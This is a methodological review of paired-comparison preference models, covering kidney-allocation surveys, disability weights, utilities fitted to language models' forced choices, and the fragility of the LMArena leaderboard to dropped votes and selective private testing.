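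An inexpensive way to check whether changes in people's answers are only noise is to repeat some pairs within a session and others on different days. If they are only noise, answers should change equally often in both cases. The second study by Boerstler and colleagues and the larger follow-up both include both kinds of repeat, but their stability figures combine them.

Boerstler and colleagues still think a single session can be adequate when the answers are likely to be clear or when 80% to 90% stability is good enough, but they would not use one to set policy on scarce organs. Their participants were few, lived mostly in the United States and had nothing at stake, so doctors' or patients' answers might be more or less stable.

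### What a forced choice hides

All these participants had to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 pairs and let one group flip a coin instead of choosing. The 62 people in that group used the coin for 275 of their 930 answers.

The 60 people who had no option to flip a coin gave the more popular patients 83% of their votes. Among people who could flip, those patients get 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if flips are left out. The half-vote rule should match the forced group if undecided people choose at random when they have to pick, but to reach 83% they would have to pick the more popular patient about 71% of the time. McElfresh and colleagues reject both rules statistically, although their test treats the votes as independent when each person cast 15 of them.

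Two of the questions had identical results under forced choice:

| | Forced to choose | Coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Question 12 | 54 to 6 | 51 to 3, with 8 coin flips |
| Question 10 | 54 to 6 | 22 to 5, with 35 coin flips |

A Bradley–Terry model of the forced answers estimates a utility difference of 2.2 for each pair, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 3.0. On question 10, however, more than half the people who were allowed to decline did so. The estimated difference for that question falls to 1.5 if the analyst drops the coin flips and to 0.6 if she splits them evenly. She can't call any of these figures correct until she knows why people declined.

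McElfresh and colleagues give an example of how this could harm patients. Two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could choose a coin flip instead, most did. A forced choice would therefore give the lighter drinker strong priority, even though most people consider the difference too small to decide who gets the kidney.

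People might decline to choose because they find the patients too similar, think both deserve the kidney, or want to avoid responsibility for the decision. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues turned some of these reasons into formulas and fitted them to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The formula based on similarity fitted best for 29 people, and the one based on both patients being deserving fitted best for 22. For another 30, a neural network with no built-in theory of indecision did best. Only 20 answers per person were used for fitting, so these counts give a rough idea of how people vary but can't be used to determine why any one person declined.

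Forced answers contain much less evidence about why people are undecided. Among 132 people without a coin, the formula for people who are undecided when patients are similar fitted as well as the one for people who are undecided when patients are very different. Both fitted better than the standard model, perhaps because they double the utility difference before converting it to a probability. The researchers had restricted the feature weights to a fixed range, so the standard model could not represent preferences as strong as those the other two could.

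A survey can avoid part of this problem by letting people decline to choose and recording that as a separate answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also treats indecision as a meaningful result, and finds it far more common in people than in language models.

### Weights for a kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's forced choices to set numbers in an allocation algorithm, though only in simulation. In a kidney exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. A program searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. It often finds several equally large sets, and the study used public preferences to choose among them.

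In a first survey, 100 people said which attributes a policy ought to consider. The three most popular were age, health-related behavior and general health. Two values for each attribute gave eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then each compared all 28 pairs of profiles, making 8,092 choices in total. The table gives the fitted strengths and the corresponding utilities, with the top profile's utility set to zero.

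| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 | −2.27 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | −3.33 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | −3.73 |
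| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 | −4.48 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | −5.89 |

Freedman and colleagues report no intervals. If all the choices were independent, the smallest gap between neighboring profiles, 0.39, would have a standard error of about 0.08, so sampling error would be unlikely to change the order. An interval based on that standard error would not account for people who would change their answers in a later session, people who would rather have flipped a coin, or differences between online workers and the people an exchange serves.

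The top profile is about four times as strong as the second, which means that people choose the first over the second about 81% of the time. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. They also refused to let the weights override the number of transplants, because they had not asked anyone whether two patients of one kind should take priority over three of another.

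In simulations of five years of matching, the original program matched about 62% of patients with each profile. Adding the weights hardly changed the total number of matches, but the program then matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of this effect was among patients who are hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

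The researchers then replaced the strengths with almost equal weights in the same order: 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on. The results barely changed. The method is therefore robust to errors in the size of the utilities, but even a tiny difference between two utilities can decide the outcome. According to the fitted model, people choose the 30-year-old heavy drinker over the healthy 70-year-old light drinker 60% of the time. When a tie comes down to those two patients, the program picks the younger one every time. A rule that abstained on such pairs and drew lots would be closer to the public's divided choices.

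Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They would first want expert advice, finer categories and the involvement of patients, donors and surgeons.

### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study, a much larger project, already uses numbers from paired comparisons to estimate how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. To combine losses from illness and early death, it gives every health state a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). Ten years in a state with a weight of 0.2 count as two lost years.

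Ten health experts set the first large collection of weights, which covered 483 health states. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* recounts that critics objected to relying on so small a group. Later versions used answers from more than 60,000 members of the public. For the 2010 edition, researchers surveyed 14,710 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 over the internet, according to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*. Respondents read short descriptions of two people in different health states and said which person was healthier. The surveys therefore measure judgments about health, which may differ from judgments about how good a life is.

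The researchers fitted the choices with probit regression, which assumes normally distributed noise, as Thurstone did. To fix the zero and the unit of the scale, they also asked population health equivalence questions, in which people judge whether a program that saves lives or one that prevents an illness does more good. If people judge that preventing 5,000 cases of an illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the illness gets a weight of 0.2.

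The analyst must still choose a curve that turns utilities into weights. Suppose three states are equally spaced on the utility scale, and the extra questions give the mildest a weight of 0.1 and the most severe 0.5. A straight line gives the middle state a weight of 0.30, while a straight line on the log-odds scale gives it 0.25. Both curves fit the paired choices equally well.

Later surveys repeated the method elsewhere. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* covered 255 health states in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* covered 231 states, with 37,318 people each answering 15 paired questions and three anchoring questions. The highest Japanese weight was 0.707 (95% uncertainty interval 0.527 to 0.842), for an untreated spinal cord injury at neck level. The lowest was 0.004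 (0.001 to 0.009), for mild anemia.

Each state in the Japanese survey appeared in about 4,800 comparisons on average, so random error in the paired choices can hardly explain such wide intervals. Most of the width probably comes from the anchoring. This width matters a great deal for common, mild conditions. For example, the estimated burden of mild anemia is proportional to its weight, so the ends of its interval imply burdens that differ by a factor of nine.

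Even these intervals don't account for differences between populations. The Japanese weights correlated highly with those of the 2013 global study, but for 55 of 226 comparable states the two weights differed by more than a factor of two. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues doubted that one universal set of weights represents the preferences of disadvantaged people, so they surveyed a poor community in Cape Town (*Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, 2016).

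Anchoring is also hard to do well. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* reports that people's paired answers were substantially consistent on retest. But the researchers used anchors from the global study because earlier web surveys had produced poor answers to the equivalence questions. The Dutch weights therefore rest partly on other populations' views about illness and death.

Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried to avoid separate anchoring questions by adding "full health" and "being dead" to the paired comparisons. This fixes both ends of the scale, but nearly everyone should judge full health to be healthier than any illness, and near-unanimous answers give very little information about how far apart two states are.

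Others object that respondents must imagine an illness from a few words. The global surveys limited each description to 35 words, and *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* still uses weights derived from those surveys for the 2021 edition. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, instead calculated weights from 29,770 injured people's reports of their own health. This method relies on experience rather than imagination, but people who have adapted to an injury may rate it as less severe than newly injured people would.

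Paired comparisons may also distort the spacing between health states. Mild and moderate forms of one disease are as easy to compare as the two buses, so the estimated utility gap between them may be too large. Anchoring a few points on the scale can't correct every such gap.

### Response times

Since people hesitate over close calls, the time they take might reveal how far apart two options are. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, add this information to a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model. In one version, response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of

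$$e^{-(c_1|u_i-u_j|+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ describes how much faster a person answers as the utility gap grows and $c_2$ sets their general speed. They tested the model on 30 people choosing mobile phone contracts, and used an eye tracker to record how long each person looked at each feature. They report that the behavioral data brought the fitted models closer to people's actual preferences.

If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are known, one response time gives $c_1^2$ of information about the size of the gap, in the same units as the $p(1-p)$ from the choice itself. The kidney data allow a rough estimate. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took an average of 9.4 seconds on hard pairs and 7.6 on easy ones, and the stability of their answers corresponds to utility gaps of about 1.9 and 5.0. That makes $c_1$ about 0.07, so one response time gives about 0.005 units of information. A choice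 on a hard pair gives about 0.12, so recording response times for 25 answers would add about as much information as asking about one more hard pair.

For the easy pairs, the information from a choice is only about 0.007, and adding the response time would nearly double it. Response times may therefore be most useful for measuring large gaps. They can't show which option a person prefers, and with only a few answers, the analyst also has to estimate each person's $c_1$ and $c_2$ from the same data.

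Jiang and colleagues may also overstate the benefit of using response times. They keep all utilities between 0 and 1 and put them directly into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model never predicts a choice with more than 73% probability. Each choice is therefore less informative about strong preferences than it could be, which leaves more room for response times to improve the estimates.

A quick answer can also mean that someone isn't thinking. Keswani and colleagues found that people who answered more slowly were somewhat less stable overall. But the 153 least stable participants answered faster than another group, whose answers also varied but whose models stayed the same. A model that treats speed as a sign of a clear preference would give too much weight to these people's least reliable answers.

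## Forced-choice experiments with language models

Researchers can ask a person the same question only a few times before the person notices or gets tired. A language model normally starts each conversation with no record of the last one, so researchers can ask it about the same pair as often as they like. Utilities fitted to the model's answers predict its further answers well, but a single scale may not be enough to describe those answers. It is also unclear how much researchers can learn from the utilities about anything other than forced choices.

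### Fitting utilities to the answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two events at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times, with the normal amount of randomness in the answers.

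The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues chose pairs adaptively:

1. Compare random pairs, with every event appearing equally often, and fit utilities to the answers.
2. Among the pairs not yet used, find those whose events have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.
3. Ask about a random batch of these pairs, refit, and repeat.

An optional last step treats the fit's own confident predictions as if they were answers and fits again, which adds no evidence.

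The fit is Thurstonian, and gives each event $x$ a mean utility $\mu_x$ and its own spread $\sigma_x$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs left out of the fitting for which the utilities predict the more common answer.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that preferences become more coherent as language models grow, and they measure growth mainly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Models with higher scores gave more decisive answers that depended less on the order of the options, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out answers better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

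Later fits are about as good. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about each of the 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios ten times. He reports that 99.78% of sampled triples had no cycles and that the fitted utilities matched the system's choices on 92.79% of pairs. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted 28 sets of utilities, one for each combination of seven language models and four subjects. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% and was never below 88.9%.

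Many of these pairs are easy. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's subjects, the outcomes are numbers of people or animals saved, and a rule that always favored the larger number would get many pairs right. For each educational principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that follows it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. Accuracy was still 92.1% on Zhou and Ackerman's fourth subject, political policies, where there are no numbers to compare. The trend with MMLU scores could also arise because weak systems misread the options, which would make them look incoherent whatever their preferences.

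Mazeika and colleagues also converted utilities into exchange rates. For each country, they fitted the curve $a\ln N+b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such rates can make a mild preference look extreme. If saving ten times as many lives adds only 0.5 to the utility, a gap of 0.5 between two countries becomes a rate of ten to one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means only a 62% chance of choosing the higher-utility option.

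### Option order, wording and forced answers

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between \$3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the amount was \$10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was \$1,000, it chose the car. They conclude that language models use "always A" to express indifference, so they average the two orders and record a 50–50 split. As further evidence, they show that averaging improves held-out accuracy for many models.

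An advantage for the first position would produce the same results. Suppose that appearing first adds 5 to an option's utility, and that \$3,000 has a utility 1.5 higher than the car. GPT-4o would then choose the money 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 3% of the time when it comes second. The average is 51%, which gives an estimated utility difference of 0.06 instead of 1.5. With enough extra money, the difference would exceed 5 and the money would win in both orders. Averaging would also improve the fit, because it removes most of the position effect. An averaged 50% can therefore mean either indifference or a preference hidden by the position effect.

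Zhou and Ackerman removed the randomness from the answers when they fitted utilities, so almost nothing except swapping the order of the two options could change the answer to a given pair. The estimated utility gaps therefore depend heavily on how an analyst codes order effects.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording matters by varying the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and also placed the question after long extracts of software code. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with one another, but a high correlation over a wide range of events still allows many close pairs to change order. If two sets of normally distributed utilities have a correlation of 0.95, they order about one pair in ten differently.

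Forcing a choice also removes the option of taking no side. Autenrieth asked 17 education experts whether an AI system should give emotional support itself or recognize stress and refer the learner to a person. One expert chose direct support, eight chose referral, and eight thought both mattered, depending on context. GPT-5.1 tended to favor emotional responsiveness, and Autenrieth concludes that it does not stay neutral where experts disagree. But his prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so GPT-5.1 could not answer that both mattered, as eight of the experts did. McElfresh and colleagues' kidney survey showed how much people's answers can change when they are allowed to decline.

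### Testing for a single ordering

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether one utility per option plus random noise could explain a language model's answers. They gave seven language models with published weights and 7 to 35 billion parameters four tasks: choosing which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice.

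Every task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair in four wordings and both orders, sampled each version repeatedly, and used random letters as labels. Two of the wordings gave the system a role, such as a professional comedian.

Their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They sort the items by Borda score and, for every three items $i$, $j$ and $k$ in that order, calculate the shortfall

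$$\max\bigl(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})-p_{ik},\;0\bigr),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the observed rate of choosing $i$ over $j$. If a system chooses X over Y 70% of the time, Y over Z 80% and X over Z 65%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The test statistic is the average over all triples.

Random variation produces some shortfalls even if a single scale is correct. To estimate their size, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that gives a choice rate for each gap in Borda scores and never falls as the gap grows. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve, with the same number of answers per pair as the real data. In nearly every combination of system and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing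 the old woman rather than the athlete.

They repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and still found excess shortfalls. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car dilemmas. The 0.02-point excess is statistically significant but far too small to matter. Mixing answers from different wordings or orders therefore can't fully explain the excess shortfalls.

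This result is compatible with the very low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found, because strong stochastic transitivity can fail without any cycle.

Chawla and colleagues say that every random utility model, including Thurstonian models, implies strong stochastic transitivity. That is true only when the noise is equally large for every option. Mazeika and colleagues fit a model that gives each event its own amount of noise. Their model can therefore represent some violations of strong stochastic transitivity, so the test does not rule it out.

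The simulated comparison is also only approximate. Once an option beats nearly everything, raising its utility barely changes its Borda score, so the same utility gap produces a smaller Borda gap at the ends of the scale than in the middle. The test may therefore overstate the evidence against a single scale when utilities are widely spread. This weakness can't explain a strong cycle like the one involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

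### Several orderings in one system

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several orderings. They add a chance of answering at random to the usual mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\frac{e^{u_i^{(k)}}}{e^{u_i^{(k)}}+e^{u_j^{(k)}}}\right].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of answers that come from ordering $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of those answers that are coin flips. The model allows up to five orderings, with a prior that favors fewer. Chawla and colleagues summarize the result with an effective number of orderings, $\exp(-\sum_k\pi_k\ln\pi_k)$, which is 1 if one ordering produces every answer and 2 if two orderings each produce half.

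| Source of answers | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
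| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The asterisks mark 4 of the 29 fits where the sampling program did not converge properly, so those numbers are unreliable.

To see whether the extra orderings improve prediction, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. In most cases, the mixture's squared error was no higher than that of a plain Bradley–Terry model or one with coin flips added. The gains, which they plot without giving numbers, were largest for half-lives and car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

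The paper attributes the weak gains to the fits for jokes and populations having close to one ordering. The table contradicts this, since five of the seven systems have well over one effective ordering on jokes and four have more than two on populations. Finding several orderings therefore doesn't show that they help predict new pairs.

The opposite problem appears in eight combinations of system and task, such as Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas. In these, the fitted mixture has a single ordering, but the choices still significantly violate strong stochastic transitivity. A single Bradley–Terry ordering with coin flips always satisfies that condition, so either something other than multiple orderings causes the violations, or the test rejects too often.

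Even when several orderings fit a model's answers better than one does, they may not represent different values. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two orderings that together accounted for 41% of DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city size ranked it third, and the most common ordering ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and they interpret the orderings as competing values only for the subjective tasks.

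They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about whom self-driving cars should save. The largest ordering, with 59% of the answers, favored children and pregnant women and resembled Gemma 4 31B's single ordering (correlation 0.68). The second, with 26%, favored high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third, with the remaining 15%, was unrelated to Gemma 4's ordering. Gemma 3 12B matched neither of the two larger human orderings, and its overall ranking had a correlation of only 0.06 with Gemma 4's.

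This comparison is informative about overall patterns, but the orderings may have different origins in humans and language models. The human answers come from many people, so an ordering could belong to a separate group of them, while each language model is one system answering repeatedly. Both fits use only the choice totals for each pair, and those totals may not determine the orderings.

Chawla and colleagues checked their method on simulated data with known orderings. They report accurate recovery with up to four orderings, although the settings they list include only one, two, three and five. In their example with five, the estimated utilities correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, but errors were larger for the less common orderings and the estimated share of coin flips was too low. Recovery failed when many orderings resembled one another or when coin flips dominated. The highest numbers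 in the table, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to the limit of five, so the true numbers could be higher.

All the simulated answers came from the mixture model itself, so the checks can't show whether the method would wrongly report several orderings when the noise is unequal or correlated. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell correlated noise from several orderings.

### How refusals become preferences

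Language models sometimes refuse to choose, especially in moral dilemmas. Zhou and Ackerman count an answer that doesn't clearly pick an option as half a vote for each option. Chawla and colleagues discard such answers and use the coin-flip term for cases where a system names an option but may be picking at random.

Suppose a language model faces X and Y twenty times. It chooses X nine times and Y once, and refuses ten times.

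| Treatment of refusals | Record | Rate for X | Utility difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 9 to 1 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.13 to 4.26 |
| Half a vote each | 14 to 6 | 70% | 0.85 | −0.11 to 1.80 |

Half votes make the estimated preference much weaker and the interval narrower, because the calculation treats the ten refusals as ten more observations. The result is the same as for a system that chose X 14 times, chose Y 6 times and never refused. If the system had refused all twenty times, half votes would give a difference of zero with an interval of ±0.88, which looks like evidence of near-indifference even though the system never made a choice.

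If the analyst discards refusals, the 90% rate covers only the occasions on which the system answered, and it might have chosen differently on the others. The refusal rate is also lost unless the analyst reports it separately.

A coin-flip term also cannot recover the missing information from a single pair. If a system chooses X 70% of the time, the utility difference could be 0.85 with no coin flips, or 2.20 with coin flips half the time. Any share of coin flips from 0 to 60% fits this rate, and at 60% the utility difference is infinite. Using many pairs helps only if the chance of a coin flip is the same for all of them, but systems are more likely to refuse some questions than others.

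Uneven refusals can make a single scale look wrong. If a system chooses X over Y 90% of the time and Y over Z 90% of the time, a single Bradley–Terry scale predicts that it will choose X over Z about 99% of the time. If it refuses half the questions about X and Z, counting each refusal as half a vote for each option lowers the observed rate to 74%, below the 90% that strong stochastic transitivity requires. Picking at random instead of refusing would have the same effect, and discarding unclear answers would not remove those random picks. Chawla and colleagues' model has one coin-flip rate for each ordering, so it can't represent random answers concentrated on a few pairs and might add another ordering to fit them.

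The safest approach is to record refusals as a third answer, publish the refusal rate for each pair, and fit the utilities twice, once counting each refusal as half a vote for each option and once discarding refusals. If the order of two options differs between the fits, the analyst should withhold that order.

### Whether utilities predict behavior

Accurate predictions of held-out answers show that a system's forced choices are consistent with one another. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities estimated from such choices also affect the quality of a system's work. They asked for short essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people from a named country.

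Each system wrote two entries for the same task. One prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that system's own utilities, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Of the 8,400 pairs of entries, 54% ended in a tie. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check that prompts could produce differences in quality and that the judges could detect them.

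| Difference between the prompts | Wins for the first version, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The high-utility outcome clearly improved results in none of the 28 combinations of system and task, while the appeal for effort did so in 25. Larger utility gaps didn't help either. Each extra unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). Letting the systems reason before writing an essay made no difference. The systems solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems with a high-utility incentive, 59.5% with a low-utility one and 57.3% with none.

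These results rule out an average effect anywhere near as large as that of asking for more effort, but they don't show that the systems have no preferences. A conscientious translator who cares about a charity may work equally hard whether or not the work benefits it. A system may also treat the sponsor's promise as part of a fictional exercise. Promises of harmful outcomes did lower quality, so some promised consequences do affect the systems' output, but this could result from training against helping with harmful projects.

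In other settings, fitted utilities do predict behavior. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that language models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The evidence so far suggests the utilities predict choices and advice better than they predict effort.

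Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". They support this by showing that a linear formula can predict the utilities from a system's internal activity, with better predictions in larger systems. This result shows that the activity contains the information needed to predict the choices, but not that the system pursues the outcomes it chooses.

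Consistent answers don't show that a fitted scale measures preferences. The same method can fit a scale to a language model's answers about which city is larger. That scale may predict new answers very well, but it measures the model's information about population rather than a liking for large cities. A scale fitted to answers to "which would you prefer?" might likewise measure which answers training has made a helpful assistant likely to give.

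Zhou and Ackerman argue that, since the utilities don't act as incentives, apparently harmful preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This argument is reasonable for tasks like translation, but much less so when the system's task is to choose. If a hospital asked a language model which of two patients to treat first, a bias in its choices could harm patients whether or not the model valued anything.

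## Public rankings and strategic comparisons

Developers of language models gain users, publicity and funding from a high place in a public ranking, whereas the people who answered the kidney surveys gained nothing if one patient received a higher utility than another. The best-known ranking is LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Researchers have used its published votes to simulate how an interested party could influence a Bradley–Terry ranking. Disputes about its rules also show some of what developers have actually done.

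### How LMArena makes its ranking

A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking. The site draws a new pair after every vote, and visitors may vote as often as they like.

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, counts a tie as half a win for each side, and publishes the utilities in Elo points. LMArena's released code gives extra weight to votes on entries with few comparisons and can add terms for the style of an answer, much as Yan's model adds a term for position. It now computes the intervals from a formula instead of using the bootstrap, as an earlier version did. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has since July 2026 also ranked entries with reward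 models based on its users' preferences. Any distortion in the votes could therefore carry over into those rankings.

The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* require at least 1,000 votes before an entry appears. If all 1,000 comparisons are closely matched, the standard error is about 11 Elo points and the 95% interval is about ±22.

Arena shows a "rank spread" next to each entry's rank. It calculates the spread as Gao and colleagues do, by counting the entries whose intervals lie entirely above or below that entry's own. Arena calls two entries tied if their spreads overlap, which can hide a clear difference. Suppose A's interval is 1,410 to 1,430, B's is 1,360 to 1,420, and C's is 1,350 to 1,400. A's spread is 1 to 2 and C's is 2 to 3, so Arena calls them tied, even though A's whole interval lies above C's.

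### Fragile orders without bad intent

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. They estimated how much each vote adds to the gap between two entries, dropped the votes that add most, and refitted the model to confirm the change. The search can miss smaller sets, so the number of votes it finds is an upper limit on the minimum needed.

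| Data | Comparisons | Removals that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 (2.2%) |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, the runner-up lost to the entries in 43rd and 45th place. Surprising losses have the most influence. If an entry loses when the model gave it a 95% chance of winning, its utility falls by about 0.95 divided by its total information, compared with 0.5 divided by the same total for a loss to an equal. For an entry with 1,000 units of information, dropping two such surprising losses raises its rating by about a third of an Elo point, while the standard error is 5.5 points. The two leaders were practically tied, as their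 intervals would already have shown.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also has only six entries, so its leaders may be further apart. The basketball result favors this second explanation, because the top of that ranking is fragile even though nobody doubts who won the games.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared dropping votes with adding and reversing them. On the same 57,477 votes, reversing three changed the leader, as did dropping five or adding nine. They also tested a stricter criterion, that the lower-ranked entry's interval end up entirely above its rival's. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average but was still possible in several datasets.

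For the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data, reversing 12 votes was enough to pass the stricter test. The information formula implies that at least one of the two entries has very few comparisons, probably no more than a couple of hundred, while the average entry in that dataset has about 1,800. The result is therefore a reason for caution about entries with few comparisons more than about the whole ranking.

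Uneven sampling can also change a ranking unintentionally. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that single entries from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for entries from the smaller company Reka. They also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public entries, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

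Arena answers that it shows the best entries more often to improve users' experience, and that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased. It now promises a public list of retired entries. Reweighting can correct for pairs that were compared too often, but it can't supply missing comparisons. If an entry is retired before a later rival is added, their relative ranking depends on a chain of comparisons with other entries. That ranking is reliable only if the Bradley-Terry model holds and visitors keep asking similar questions over the years.

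When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed every vote on the most influential entry in the Chatbot Arena data, 28 others changed rank, one by ten places. Some of that movement is noise, because the removal discards 6% of the votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by also removing equal numbers of random votes. For 38% of entries, the presence or absence of one other entry still changed their rank by more than random removal could.

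### Private tests and tailored entries

Singh and colleagues mainly object to developers testing many versions privately and publishing only the best score. Because scores are noisy, this selects for luck as well as quality. They identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

To measure this, they entered two identical copies of one language model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other entries between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a gap of 17 points is indeed ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by entering several copies and keeping only the best score. With a standard error of 11 points, the better of two identical copies scores about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

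Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points from the same rough calculation. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains in their simulations, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose.

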